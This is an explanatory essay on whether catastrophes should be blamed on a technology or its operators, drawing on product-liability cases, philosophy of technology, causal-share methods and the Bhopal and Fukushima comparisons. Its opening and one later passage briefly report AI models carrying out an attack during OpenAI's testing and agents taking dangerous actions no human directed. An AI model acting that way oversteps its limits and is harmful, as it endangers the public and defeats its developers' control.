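# Blaming a technology or its operators for a catastrophe

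## What does it mean to blame a technology, or the people who run it?

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack its AI models had carried out in July, calling the attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" at the company (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

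After many industrial disasters, such as a reactor fire or a chemical plant leak, some observers conclude that the technology is too dangerous, and others that the people running it were careless. The conclusion matters because a society that blames the technology will tend to abandon or redesign it, while one that blames the operators will tend to keep it and look for better people to run it. Often both sides are saying something true, and their disagreement comes partly from the words they use.

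### The parties

In this report, a *technology* is a designed system together with the hazards it has no matter who runs it. The *operator* is the organisation that runs it, including its managers. In aviation, the operator is the airline as well as the pilot. An *overseer* is a regulator, inspector or outside evaluator that checks the operator. An *attribution* is a judgement about how far a harm is due to the technology, the operator and the overseer.

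Designers do not fit neatly into this scheme, as an accident with a factory machine shows. In June 1966 John Bexiga, an eighteen-year-old who worked nights after school at a New Jersey plant, was feeding metal discs into a punch press by hand, about one every ten seconds, and pressing a foot pedal to bring down the ram. After some 270 discs, he reached back to straighten one just as his foot went to the pedal, and the ram crushed his right hand. The press had no guard to keep his hands away. The maker, Havir, had shipped it without one because the custom of the trade was for the buyer to add it, and state law put the same duty on the factory owner. In *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp* (1972), decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court, an engineer testified that buyers "almost never" did so. He also said that makers generally fitted their larger presses with a two-button control, which keeps both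 of the worker's hands occupied at a safe distance.

Havir can be counted either as part of the technology or as one of the people to blame. The missing guard was a property of the press, whichever factory bought it. But Havir's managers had decided to leave the guard off and could have decided otherwise. The court placed the duty to fit a guard on the manufacturer wherever doing so was feasible.

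Blame can shift when someone removes a guard that the maker supplied. In the Second Circuit's *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, a seventeen-year-old in his first week on the job caught his hand in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed while his employer owned it. He could not sue over the design, but he could sue because the machine carried no warning to use it only with the guard. Jurors found the maker, the employer and the worker all partly at fault. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a 2024 case in which coworkers had taken the guard off a grinder to speed up the work, and the maker was not held liable.

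With AI, the designer and the operator are often the same company. A *developer* designs and trains an AI system, and is also its operator while testing or using it. If a model does damage during its developer's own tests, "they built it badly" and "they ran it badly" are both complaints about the same firm. Blaming the *technology* must then mean, more narrowly, that the hazard would have existed whichever competent developer had built the system.

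### Three questions in one word

The word "blame" covers at least three questions: what caused the harm, who deserves censure or must pay for it, and what to expect next time from the same kind of machine or the same firm. People switch between them without noticing, although the answers can differ for a single event.

A stock example from law teaching shows that a person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. In Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a trolley driver is speeding when a tree falls and injures a passenger. Had the trolley gone slightly faster or slower, the tree would have missed it. The speeding was therefore a "but-for" cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. Yet courts do not normally hold a person liable for harm that came about through such a freak coincidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which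 distinguishes "cause in fact" from the "proximate" or legal cause that liability also requires. The driver deserves a reprimand for speeding, but hardly for the injury. Falling trees would presumably hit slow trolleys about as often as fast ones, so a company that wanted fewer such injuries would do better to maintain the trees than to slow its trolleys.

Censure and payment can separate as well. Under strict liability a firm must pay for certain harms even if it did nothing wrong.

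The punch press accident was less unusual, but the questions of cause, responsibility and recurrence still have different answers. The causes included the missing guard, the slip of a foot and a foreman's decision to put Bexiga on a machine he had never used before. The court was willing to hold the manufacturer liable, although the statute required the factory to fit guards. And if buyers almost never fitted guards, the same accident was likely at other factories, whatever happened to the managers at this one. For anyone deciding whether to keep, change or ban a technology, the likelihood of recurrence matters most, and a finding of guilt is only indirect evidence of it.

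On this view, California and OpenAI are partly addressing different questions, and both could be right. The attorney general is mainly saying who should answer for the July attack, while OpenAI is making a claim about what to expect from any lab.

### The substitution test

In theory, two questions can test whether the technology or its operator caused the harm. Would the harm still have happened if a careful operator had run the same technology? Would it still have happened if the same operator had run a different technology? This *substitution test* applies the lawyers' but-for test twice. Here are its four possible results for a hypothetical boiler explosion.

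| What was wrong | Careful crew, same boiler | Same crew, different boiler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew wired the safety valve shut, as it would have done on any boiler | No explosion | Explosion | Only the operator mattered |
| The valve had a flaw that no reasonable inspection would find | Explosion | No explosion | Only the technology mattered |
| The valve needed cleaning by hand every week, and the crew skipped it | No explosion | No explosion | Either change would have prevented the harm |
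| The crew wired shut a valve that had a hidden flaw anyway | Explosion | Explosion | Neither change would have prevented the harm |

The uncleaned valve is the sort of case that people can argue about for years. Whoever says that the crew caused the explosion is right, and so is whoever says that nobody should have built a boiler that needed cleaning every week. Bexiga's accident belongs here too, since a guard from either the maker or the factory would probably have saved his hand. (Whether one can then divide the blame into percentages is a separate problem.)

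Taken literally, the but-for test gives an absurd result when the valve was both flawed and wired shut. It clears both the crew and the boiler, because correcting either fault alone would not have prevented the explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases overdetermination, where each of two causes was enough without the other, and reports that courts still hold every culpable party liable. The remedy is to imagine a careful crew and a sound valve together. If that would have prevented the explosion, each fault was sufficient. If the boiler would have burst anyway, because an earthquake brought down the building, the cause lies elsewhere.

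Timing can also mislead people about what to blame. Suppose a careless crew burns down a plant on Monday, and a hidden flaw would have destroyed it on Tuesday. With a careful crew, the plant would have lasted one more day. The crew still caused the fire, and courts treat the cause that took effect first as the legal cause. But a company with ten more plants of the same design should still worry about the flaw.

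A bigger difficulty is choosing the substitute, because the answer depends on how careful we assume a "careful operator" to be. An ideal factory in place of Bexiga's employer would have fitted the guard, but a typical one, if the engineer was right, would have had the same accident. So the same evidence will lead us to blame the operator or the design, depending on the standard. The choice of replacement technology raises the same problem, because a crew that wires valves shut will make any boiler unsafe, but not an electric heater. Anyone who says that a competent operator would have prevented a disaster should also say whether such operators exist and how common they are.

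Nobody can rerun an accident to see whether a warning would have prevented it. In the 1999 grinder ruling, the maker, Hobart, argued that no one had shown that a warning would have changed what the worker or the employer did. The Second Circuit replied that some carelessness is wrongful because it has a strong tendency to cause the kind of injury that followed. In that situation, the tendency is enough evidence to begin with, and the careless party has to show that this case was the exception. That seems a sensible way to decide who pays, but it depends on knowing how such cases usually go, and with a new technology there may be very few cases.

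### Can a tool be good or bad?

An older philosophical dispute underlies these. One camp holds that tools are neutral and only their use is good or bad. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* illustrates this view with the American gun lobby's slogan, "guns don't kill people, people do." Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that a hammer works equally well for building a house or crushing a skull.

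The most careful defence of the view that technology is value-neutral comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt. As Miller reconstructs it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that if an artifact contained values, we should be able to find them by examining it. We cannot, he concludes, so it contains none, or contains them only in some trivial sense. The blueprint of a supposedly racist bridge, for example, gives the height of the overpass and many other numbers, but Pitt sees no racism in it. The view is also attractive in practice, because censure only works on people. Heyndels, who rejects neutrality, agrees that people are the proper targets of blame, but warns that developers can use the neutrality claim to dodge responsibility for what they have made.

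Heyndels replies to Pitt that an artifact has a function as well as physical materials, and that historians and sociologists can discover that function through ordinary research. For example, spikes on a city bench are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Miller similarly proposes that if a value-laden function requires certain physical features, and nothing else reasonably justifies them, the artifact embodies the value.

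This looks right, but it settles little about disasters. Heyndels takes the neutrality thesis to be that artifacts *cannot* embody values. One spiked bench is enough to refute that thesis, but any other given machine may still be neutral. The philosophers are also arguing about values, whereas disasters involve hazards. A tank of unstable chemicals may be neutral in every sense that Pitt cares about and still blow up. A more useful remark here, from Edge's *Technologies Have Biases*, is that guns are much more biased toward killing than pillows are, even though people have killed with pillows. That claim is about what tends to happen, so one can accept it without any theory of values.

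A rival view is that some designs bring their own dangers or demand certain institutions. The French theorist Jacques Ellul, in a passage quoted by Aberystwyth University, insisted that technique has effects of its own "quite apart from how it is used". Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is the classic text, best known for its example of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses, and so Black passengers, away from the beaches. Historians have disputed that story. Winner's other argument, which does not depend on the bridges, matters more for catastrophes. It is that some technologies more or less require a particular kind of organisation around them. The atom bomb, for example, is so lethal that any state that owns one has to keep it under rigid central command.

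The best case for this view is roughly that if a technology is safe only in the hands of an unusually disciplined organisation, and such organisations are rare or hard to sustain for decades, then the need for one is a fact about the technology. On this argument, an operator that falls short has failed to meet a requirement of the design. In Miller's account, Winner also distinguished features of a whole type of technology from features of particular specimens. Havir's press was a bad specimen, because presses with two-button controls already existed. The bomb's danger belongs to the type, because the people who want a bomb want one that can destroy a city.

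Others treat the tool and its user as one system. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, says that when someone is shot we should locate agency in the gun and the shooter together, because having the gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Engineers and historians use the term "sociotechnical system" for hardware plus the people and organisations that make it work. The strongest argument for this view is that the parts change one another. A foot pedal leaves the operator's hands free, and a factory that requires a disc every ten seconds keeps those hands near the ram, but neither the pedal nor the pace is dangerous without the other.

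Miller is sympathetic but doubts that appeals to experience can support Verbeek's argument. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick, whereas the writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, was sure he would eventually pull the trigger. The one-system view is probably the most accurate of the three as a description of how disasters happen, but it is much less help in deciding what to change. If "technology" includes the people who run it, there is nothing left to substitute, which is the reason for keeping the narrower definition.

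The view that technology is neutral is especially hard to defend for AI agents. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) notes that most of the case against neutrality rests on technologies without AI, and argues that AI systems can embody moral values. A hammer needs someone to swing it, whereas OpenAI described its agents as able to take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Defenders of neutrality can still reply that humans chose to run the test. California also relies on that choice. The Los Angeles Times quotes its complaint about OpenAI's "choice to test models it knew to be dangerous".

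### The remedies

Each way of assigning blame suggests a remedy. If one operator was careless where others would not have been, the natural response is discipline, such as fines, dismissals or a court order. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports, for example, that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If many operators would have been careless but some can do the job well, licensing makes more sense. If the fault lies in a particular design and a safer one exists, the answer is redesign, as with the two-button press. A ban is the remedy when the whole type of technology is dangerous and no operator we can realistically expect would contain the danger.

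People who see a technology and its operators as one system usually want several of these measures together. OpenAI's leaders have compared AI safeguards to the combination of better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer.

OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that every major lab has met the same problem. If that is true, disciplining OpenAI alone may not be enough, because an order against one lab doesn't change the others. But it would not show that the technology is at fault, since the labs may share the problem either because AI agents are inherently hard to contain or because all the labs are rushing.

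## Can the blame be divided into shares?

Either of two changes would have prevented the accident on Bexiga's unguarded press. In such cases, how the two causes worked together determines whether a division of blame, such as 60% to the maker and 40% to the factory, measures anything.

### Causes that add up and causes that interact

The classic argument comes from the biologist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. He first published it in 1974 while attacking claims about how much of human intelligence comes from genes. In his example, two men are building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who did more.

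The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a similar contrast in 1988, and *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) retells his example from physics. When gravity and an electric force act on the same particle, each adds the same acceleration whether or not the other is present, so a physicist can say how much of the motion comes from each. Genes and upbringing do not combine this way, because neither produces any exam results without the other. Even a child with the best genes would get none without food or schooling.

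Shares make sense when each cause has the same effect with or without the other. When the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present, the causes *interact*, and the shares no longer add up to the total. The invented example below gives the yearly risk of a serious accident at one plant.

| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Benign technology | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
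| Hazardous technology | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose a careless operator is running the hazardous technology and the plant blows up. A careful operator would have cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a 99% reduction. A benign technology would also have cut it by 99%. If these percentages are shares of the blame, they sum to 198%.

The arithmetic is correct. Imagine a million such plants running for a year, with 10,000 accidents among them. One accident would have happened even with a benign technology and careful operators. The hazardous technology and carelessness each add 99 on their own. The remaining 9,801 need both, so either a benign technology or careful operators would prevent them, and we have counted them twice.

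If the effects of the two causes had simply added together, there would have been only 199 accidents. Replacing either bad element would then have prevented just under half of them, and the two shares would have totaled almost 100%.

Nearly all the accidents in the table come from the two causes acting together. The causes are independent in another sense, since each multiplies the risk by 100 whether or not the other is present, so they contribute equally on a multiplicative scale. But the plain count matters more here, because the number of people killed depends on the number of accidents.

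### The equal split

The best-known way to make the shares add up is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide winnings among cooperating players. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order.

Among the million plants, one accident would have happened without either the hazardous technology or the careless operators. If the technology is added first, it adds 99 accidents, and carelessness then adds 9,900. If carelessness is added first, it adds 99 and the technology adds 9,900. Averaged over the two orders, each cause adds 4,999.5 accidents, or 49.995% of the total of 10,000. The remaining 0.01% is the accident that would have happened anyway.

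The figures now sum to 100% only because the method split the 9,801 shared accidents in half. This equal split is a convention about fairness, not something derived from the accident statistics, though it is reasonable if there is nothing else to go on. The calculation also assumes that we have picked the right "benign" technology and "careful" operator as a starting point.

A nearly equal split of blame can hide how many accidents each remedy would leave, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. Suppose the invented figures were different, so that the hazardous technology with a careful operator causes 1,000 accidents a year per million plants, the benign technology with a careless operator causes 10, and the hazardous technology with a careless operator still causes 10,000. The Shapley value then gives the technology 55% of the blame and the operator 45%. Yet replacing the operators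 would leave 1,000 accidents, while replacing the technology would leave 10.

### Compared with what?

Anyone who asks why a disaster happened is comparing it, usually without saying so, with cases where no disaster happened. These cases are called the *comparison class*, and choosing different ones can change the answer.

Suppose that the exploded plant was a reactor, and that its twin across the river did not explode. The two have the same design, so whatever explains the difference has to be something about the operator. If we compare the reactor with a wind farm instead, the explanation is the technology, because a wind farm has no core to melt, however badly someone runs it. Both explanations are true. A utility choosing a plant manager needs the first comparison, and a government choosing between energy sources needs the second. They can argue for a long time without noticing that they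 are asking different questions.

Northcott defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with that cause minus the outcome with some stated alternative, while other conditions stay the same. In an example he takes from Sober, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead. The shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson's shot, if Watson was standing by with a revolver and would have fired instead. Northcott thinks this definition works for both physics and biology, whereas Sober had concluded that different sciences apportion causes in different ways. On either view, it is incomplete to say only that the operator was "the bigger cause".

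Keeping the other conditions the same is difficult because wind farms and reactors usually belong to different companies, so comparing their accident records partly compares the companies. Isolating the effect of the technology requires estimating what would happen if the careless reactor operator ran a wind farm.

Statistics on a whole industry also depend on an unstated comparison class. In Northcott's version of the cornfield example, switching between three fertilisers changes the height of the plants by 60 cm, while switching between three strains of seed changes it by 10 cm. Fertiliser seems to matter more, but the result could have been the reverse if the fertilisers had been similar and the strains very different.

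Now take an industry in which every plant uses the same hazardous technology, and half the operators are careless. With the figures in the table, all the differences in risk between plants come from the operators. A statistician could correctly report that operators account for 100% of the variation and technology for none. But replacing the technology everywhere would still prevent 99% of the accidents. Lewontin's complaint about genetics was the same: a trait can vary only because of genes in today's population, and a simple change of environment can still transform it. (How much real operators differ is a separate question, for accident records to answer.)

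### The factor that stands out

People rarely state their comparison class. They tend to name whatever was unusual as "the cause" and treat the rest as background, a habit the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described in *Causation in the Law*. A house fire needs oxygen, but people don't normally blame the oxygen. If a fire broke out because oxygen leaked into a laboratory that was supposed to exclude it, they would call the leak the cause. The choice also depends on who is asking. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, an Indian peasant blames a famine on the drought, while a world food authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves.

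"Unusual" can mean rare or contrary to the rules. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe described a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both did, people tended to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although both were necessary. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that we look for causes to learn what to change, and that it usually makes sense to change the thing that was out of place.

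This rule works well for everyday repairs but poorly for judging a technology, because a hazard that everyone lives with does not stand out. After a fatal car crash, we ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding. We don't usually say that the cause was a system in which ordinary people drive heavy vehicles past pedestrians, though the crash would not have happened without it either. Unguarded presses were also normal in 1966, so in Bexiga's accident the boy's reach under the ram stood out. A new technology probably has the opposite problem. Because it is unfamiliar, it may attract blame for a lapse that would have caused trouble with any machine.

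In the hypothetical industry where all the plants share one design, the careless operator will look like the cause of each explosion because only the operators differ between plants. This doesn't show whether it would be better to replace the operators or the design.

### What formal methods can and cannot settle

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to divide responsibility more rigorously in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, using a real case that resembles the invented plant. In Norwegian data from 1986, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.51% for people with both. For a smoker exposed to asbestos, not smoking would have removed 85% of the risk and avoiding asbestos would have removed 79%, which adds up to 164%.

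Luo and colleagues sort the patients who were exposed to both smoking and asbestos by which exposures it took to make them ill. Some needed both, some would have fallen ill from smoking alone but not asbestos alone, or the reverse, some would have fallen ill from either alone, and a few would have fallen ill with neither. No one can tell which group a given patient belongs to, but the risks for people with neither exposure, smoking only, asbestos only, and both limit how large each group can be. Between 67% and 79% of the patients needed both. The method assumes that people with different exposures did not already differ in ways that affect their risk, and that neither exposure ever protects anyone. It also requires a rule for dividing responsibility within each group.

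One rule assigns all the responsibility to a cause that acts alone and divides it equally among causes that act together. Under this rule, smoking gets 51.77% of the responsibility, asbestos 45.57% and background factors 2.66%. For two causes, the rule matches the Shapley value. But another rule, which treats negligent exposure at work as more blameworthy than smoking, puts asbestos ahead with 56% to 57%. A third rule gives background factors 37%, more than either exposure.

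The data had not changed, so the differences come entirely from the rules. The choice of rule matters less when one cause does most of the damage on its own. In a made-up version of the data, Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone to 4%, and asbestos then got a larger share than smoking under all four rules.

*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) explains why methods of this kind disagree. Weitze considers two causes, each either present or absent, and assumes at first that we know what would have happened in every combination. Weitze proves that any method meeting some modest requirements, such as giving no credit to a cause with no effect, gives each cause the whole effect it would have had alone, plus some fraction of the joint effect. Any fraction satisfies the requirements, so the Shapley value is one of infinitely many options. Weitze recommends reporting the whole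 range instead of choosing a single fraction.

The range of possible shares can be narrow when the causes hardly interact. Weitze reanalysed a Jamaican experiment that gave toddlers with stunted growth extra food, psychological stimulation or both, and measured their earnings as adults. The two treatments hardly interacted, and the estimated contribution of stimulation lay between 0.172 and 0.178 on a logarithmic scale, whatever the method. In the invented plant, almost all the added risk comes from the operator and the technology acting together, so the operator's share of it can be anything from about 1% to about 99%, and so can the technology's.

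Blame is harder to divide when one cause influences the other. If a machine needs tedious cleaning every week, its crew may learn to skip steps, and it is unclear whether the resulting harm is due to the machine or the crew. Weitze counts this as a joint effect too, and different versions of the Shapley value divide it differently. The requirements do at least rule out blaming whoever last touched the controls simply because they were last. Advertisers often make the same mistake when they credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if it had no effect.

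These figures all describe average risks. A particular explosion raises the further problem of what would have happened otherwise in that one case. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) motivates this problem with a reactor that shuts down after a cooling fault. In a small numerical example from the paper, one event raises the chance of a second from 30% to 60%, and the second raises the chance of harm from 20% to 80%. If all three occur, the probability that preventing the first event would have prevented the harm could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%. The rates show how often each outcome happens with and without its cause, but not whether those would be the same cases. This uncertainty remains even when investigators know everything that occurred and the exact rates, and can assume that unrelated factors drive each step.

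The equivalent range is much narrower for the invented plant. If the table is right, and careless operators did not end up with worse plants for some hidden reason, the probability that a careful operator would have prevented the explosion is at least 99%, and the same is true of a benign technology. We can be nearly certain what either change would have done and still set the operator's share of the blame at 1% or at 99%. More investigation cannot settle the share, because there is hardly anything left to find out about the accident.

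Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, conclude that causation does not come in shares. In their view, something either was a cause of a particular event or was not. When we say that one cause contributed more, we mean some other quantity that does come in degrees, and there are several. For example, oxygen was more necessary to a forest fire than lightning was, because the fire could not have started without oxygen, while a careless smoker might have lit it without the lightning. But the lightning came much closer to being enough by itself.

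They also imagine two directors who bankrupt a company. One loses a million dollars through mild negligence that people usually tolerate, and the other loses a hundred thousand through outrageous negligence. We can hold the first responsible for more of the loss and the second for worse conduct, and asking which of them was more of a cause adds nothing to that.

Baron and colleagues think that all these quantities cannot be combined into an overall score. They borrow a theorem from the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' preferences into one ranking. They assume that an overall score must be able to rank any set of causes, respect unanimous agreement among the separate measures, compare two causes without regard to a third, and not let one measure always decide. Arrow proved that no ranking method can meet all such conditions.

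The argument is weaker here than it looks, because Arrow's proof needs at least three candidates. If we rank only the technology and the operator, a simple majority of the measures would satisfy the conditions, though the theorem applies again once we add the overseer. The argument from the directors is better and doesn't depend on a theorem. Baron and colleagues also limit their claim to single events. They find it plausible that one general type of cause is stronger than another, as when doctors say that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. People deciding whether to keep a technology mostly need general claims like that, so they can accept the argument and still compare risks.

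### Rough shares

Courts have to decide cases even though philosophers disagree. Under an older American rule, victims whose own carelessness had contributed to an injury could recover nothing. *Causal Comparisons* (Strassfeld, 1992) reports that by the mid-1980s, 44 states had adopted some form of comparative negligence, which reduces their compensation instead. At least sixteen told juries to compare causes, either alone or together with the parties' fault.

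Dividing the blame is awkward when the victim was careless and the manufacturer is liable without having been careless, because the manufacturer has no negligence to compare with the victim's. A justice of California's Supreme Court likened the jury's task to comparing a quart of milk with a metal bar three feet long. Many legal writers go further and call causal comparisons meaningless, because if the harm needed both causes, neither was more necessary than the other. Strassfeld replies that such comparisons have too many meanings, and proposes combining a judgment about what would have happened otherwise with one about responsibility. Strassfeld concedes that any such system will be inexact, but adds that "rough justice may be the best we can aspire to".

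Dividing blame into shares seems right for compensation. The shares have to add up to 100%, because someone must pay each dollar of damages once, and a rough division is often fairer than making one party bear everything. The jurors in the meat grinder case did not need a theory of causation to sensibly divide fault among the maker, the employer and the worker.

The objection is that the percentages look like measurements, and people will use them that way. Reductions in risk do not have to add up to 100%. If a jury applied the equal split to the invented plant, it would find the operator about 50% at fault. An official might then suppose that a better operator would halve the risk, to 1 accident a year for every 200 plants, when the true figure would be 1 for every 10,000.

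## What do comparisons between operators of the same technology show?

After a real disaster, nobody has a table of exact risks like the one for the invented plant. The closest substitute is usually another operator that ran the same technology without a disaster. In a *matched comparison*, investigators hold the design as constant as they can and look at what changes with the people running it. There are unusually close matches for a pesticide plant in India, a nuclear power station in Japan and an airliner model that crashed twice. People have drawn strong conclusions from all three, often stronger than the match can support.

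### Bhopal and its sister plant

Early on 3 December 1984, a relief valve opened on a storage tank at Union Carbide India's plant in Bhopal, and a cloud of methyl isocyanate (MIC) spread over nearby shantytowns. MIC is a highly toxic intermediate, a chemical that a plant makes only to turn into something else, in this case pesticides. Hailwood and Gyenes's *Safety Culture and Major Accidents* puts the early deaths at close to 2,000. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *December 3, 1984* gives a toll of at least 3,000 killed and perhaps more than half a million injured.

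There is plenty of evidence against the operator. The plant was unprofitable and in decline, according to Hailwood and Gyenes, and important safety equipment was missing or out of order. A 1982 survey by the American parent company, Union Carbide Corporation, had found major safety problems in the MIC unit. Union Carbide maintains that the plant had dealt with all of them well before the leak, and that none of the recommended changes would have affected the leak.

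Two and a half years after the leak, the company also filed with an Indian court a study by the consultants Arthur D. Little, who had concluded that only sabotage could have caused the release. Hailwood and Gyenes consider that investigation incomplete and report that at least four scenarios remain possible. Even if the consultants were right, sabotage would explain how the leak began, but not why the safety equipment was broken or why tampering with one tank could poison a city.

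Union Carbide made MIC at both Bhopal and Institute, West Virginia. The Institute plant had made it since the 1960s and had gone some twenty years without a disaster comparable to Bhopal's. According to the National Academies' *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience*, the company built the Bhopal unit in the late 1970s to meet demand abroad. The Los Angeles Times (1985) called the two plants "almost identical", but Bhopal was in much worse repair and probably got less attention from the local authorities.

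That seems to show the operator was at fault, and Union Carbide encouraged this conclusion. It stopped making MIC at Institute for five months, spent about $5 million on safety at the plant, and said that a disaster like Bhopal could not happen there.

On 11 August 1985, three months after the restart, a reactor that the Institute plant was using for storage released about 3,800 pounds of chemicals. Coppock reports in *Communicating Corporate Disaster* that a faulty flow meter had let in too much of the ingredient aldicarb oxime. Engineers then rigged up a temporary pipeline to move the mixture into the reactor, which had been idle since 1984. The company acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Equipment, Human Error Blamed in Carbide Leak* that workers thought the reactor was empty. Accidental heating set off a reaction inside it. Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28 of them, but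 nobody died.

The emergency response was also worrying. The shift supervisor tried to predict the cloud's path with a new $80,000 computer system, but the company had programmed it for only three chemicals, which did not include aldicarb oxime (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The supervisor used MIC as a stand-in, and the program predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant. The cloud actually drifted over a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre. The plant physician told hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant, although the company had classed it in the most toxic of its four categories.

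The leak is poor evidence about whether the MIC store at Institute was safe, because aldicarb oxime is not made from MIC, but it is better evidence about the operator. Eight months after Bhopal, with the national press watching, workers at the better of Union Carbide's two plants did not know what was in one of their vessels. The two plants probably did differ, but by less than the company had claimed.

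Institute also allows the reverse comparison, because the plant stayed put while its owners changed. Rhône-Poulenc bought it in 1986 and Bayer in the early 2000s. In 1993 an explosion killed one worker, and the president of the college next door complained that a tank holding 30,000 pounds of MIC had stood within 250 feet of it. Federal inspectors concluded that Rhône-Poulenc had tried to raise production without regard for safety. In 2008, under Bayer, operators bypassed safety devices while restarting a unit, and a vessel exploded and killed two of them. The monitors that should have detected an MIC leak had been out of order since May. Neither explosion became a second Bhopal, but it is hard to blame Union Carbide's peculiar habits for accidents under two later owners. (Then again, a buyer usually takes over the old staff and equipment along with the site, so these were not entirely new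 operators.)

All these owners also kept large stores of MIC. By 2008 Institute held up to 200,000 pounds, about ten days of normal production, because the pesticide units needed between 5,000 and 100,000 pounds a day and a reserve covered the variation. In Rhône-Poulenc's worst-case scenario, a release of 253,600 pounds would have produced life-threatening concentrations up to nine miles away. A good operator can make such a release much less likely, but can't rule it out while the plant stores that much MIC.

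Pesticide makers did not strictly need to store MIC in a tank. Until 1978, Union Carbide made carbaryl, one of its main pesticides, by a route that did not start from MIC. DuPont had bought MIC from Institute but could no longer get it in bulk after Bhopal. This supply problem prompted DuPont to develop a process that made MIC and consumed it almost at once. The work took about six months and was finished by June 1985, according to the timeline in the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

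If the Bhopal plant had used a process like DuPont's, it would have had very little MIC to release. Union Carbide could not simply have copied the method, since DuPont was making a different pesticide, but bulk storage was plainly a choice. Bhopal therefore resembles the boiler that needed cleaning every week, because either better operation or a design that did not depend on good operation would probably have prevented the disaster. The comparison with Institute cannot confirm that better operation would have been enough, because no one knows how Institute's tanks, before the $5 million of improvements, would have withstood whatever happened to the tank in Bhopal.

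### Fukushima and Onagawa

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 struck several nuclear power stations on Japan's north-east coast, including Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa. Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had three meltdowns. Onagawa, owned by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the epicentre and shut down safely. Ryu and Meshkati (2014) stress in *Onagawa* that the two stations had much in common, including reactor type, dates of operation and regulator.

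| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | TEPCO | Tohoku Electric |
| Distance from the epicentre | about 183 km | 123 km |
| Height of the site above the sea | 10 m | 14.8 m |
| Height of the tsunami | 13.1 m | about 13 m |
| Outcome | three meltdowns | safe shutdown |

The Onagawa heights come from Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, who were engineers at Tohoku Electric. (Ryu and Meshkati give a wave of 14.3 metres there.)

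The most important row is the height of the site. Daiichi's site was a natural bluff 35 metres high until TEPCO cut 25 metres off it in 1967. Lowering it made the plant cheaper to build and equipment easier to bring in. AIChE's *Profits over Safety Culture at Fukushima, Explains Report* (2015) explains that it also made it easier to pump seawater to the reactors, and put the buildings on solid bedrock to protect them against earthquakes. So TEPCO did prepare for earthquakes, though it neglected the danger from tsunamis.

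At Onagawa, old records and interviews with local people suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres. Tohoku Electric nevertheless set up a committee of nine experts, which met from 1968 to 1980. They warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might cause a higher tsunami than the better-known ones of 1896 and 1933. They chose a site about 15 metres above the sea.

*‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster* gives a more dramatic account, in which one man, Tohoku Electric vice president Yanosuke Hirai, supposedly insisted on 14.8 metres when colleagues thought 12 would be enough. It describes the 14.8 metres as the height of a breakwater, but Sasagawa and Hirata make clear that it was the level of the ground. The company's engineers may have had their own reasons to prefer a story about a careful committee. On either account, someone at Tohoku Electric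 took a danger seriously when the available estimates did not require it, and a 12-metre site would have flooded.

Even so, the earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, which left the site only roughly 80 centimetres above the wave. Water still got into a basement of one reactor building through an intake channel. A slightly bigger wave might have made Onagawa a second example of the danger of building reactors by the sea.

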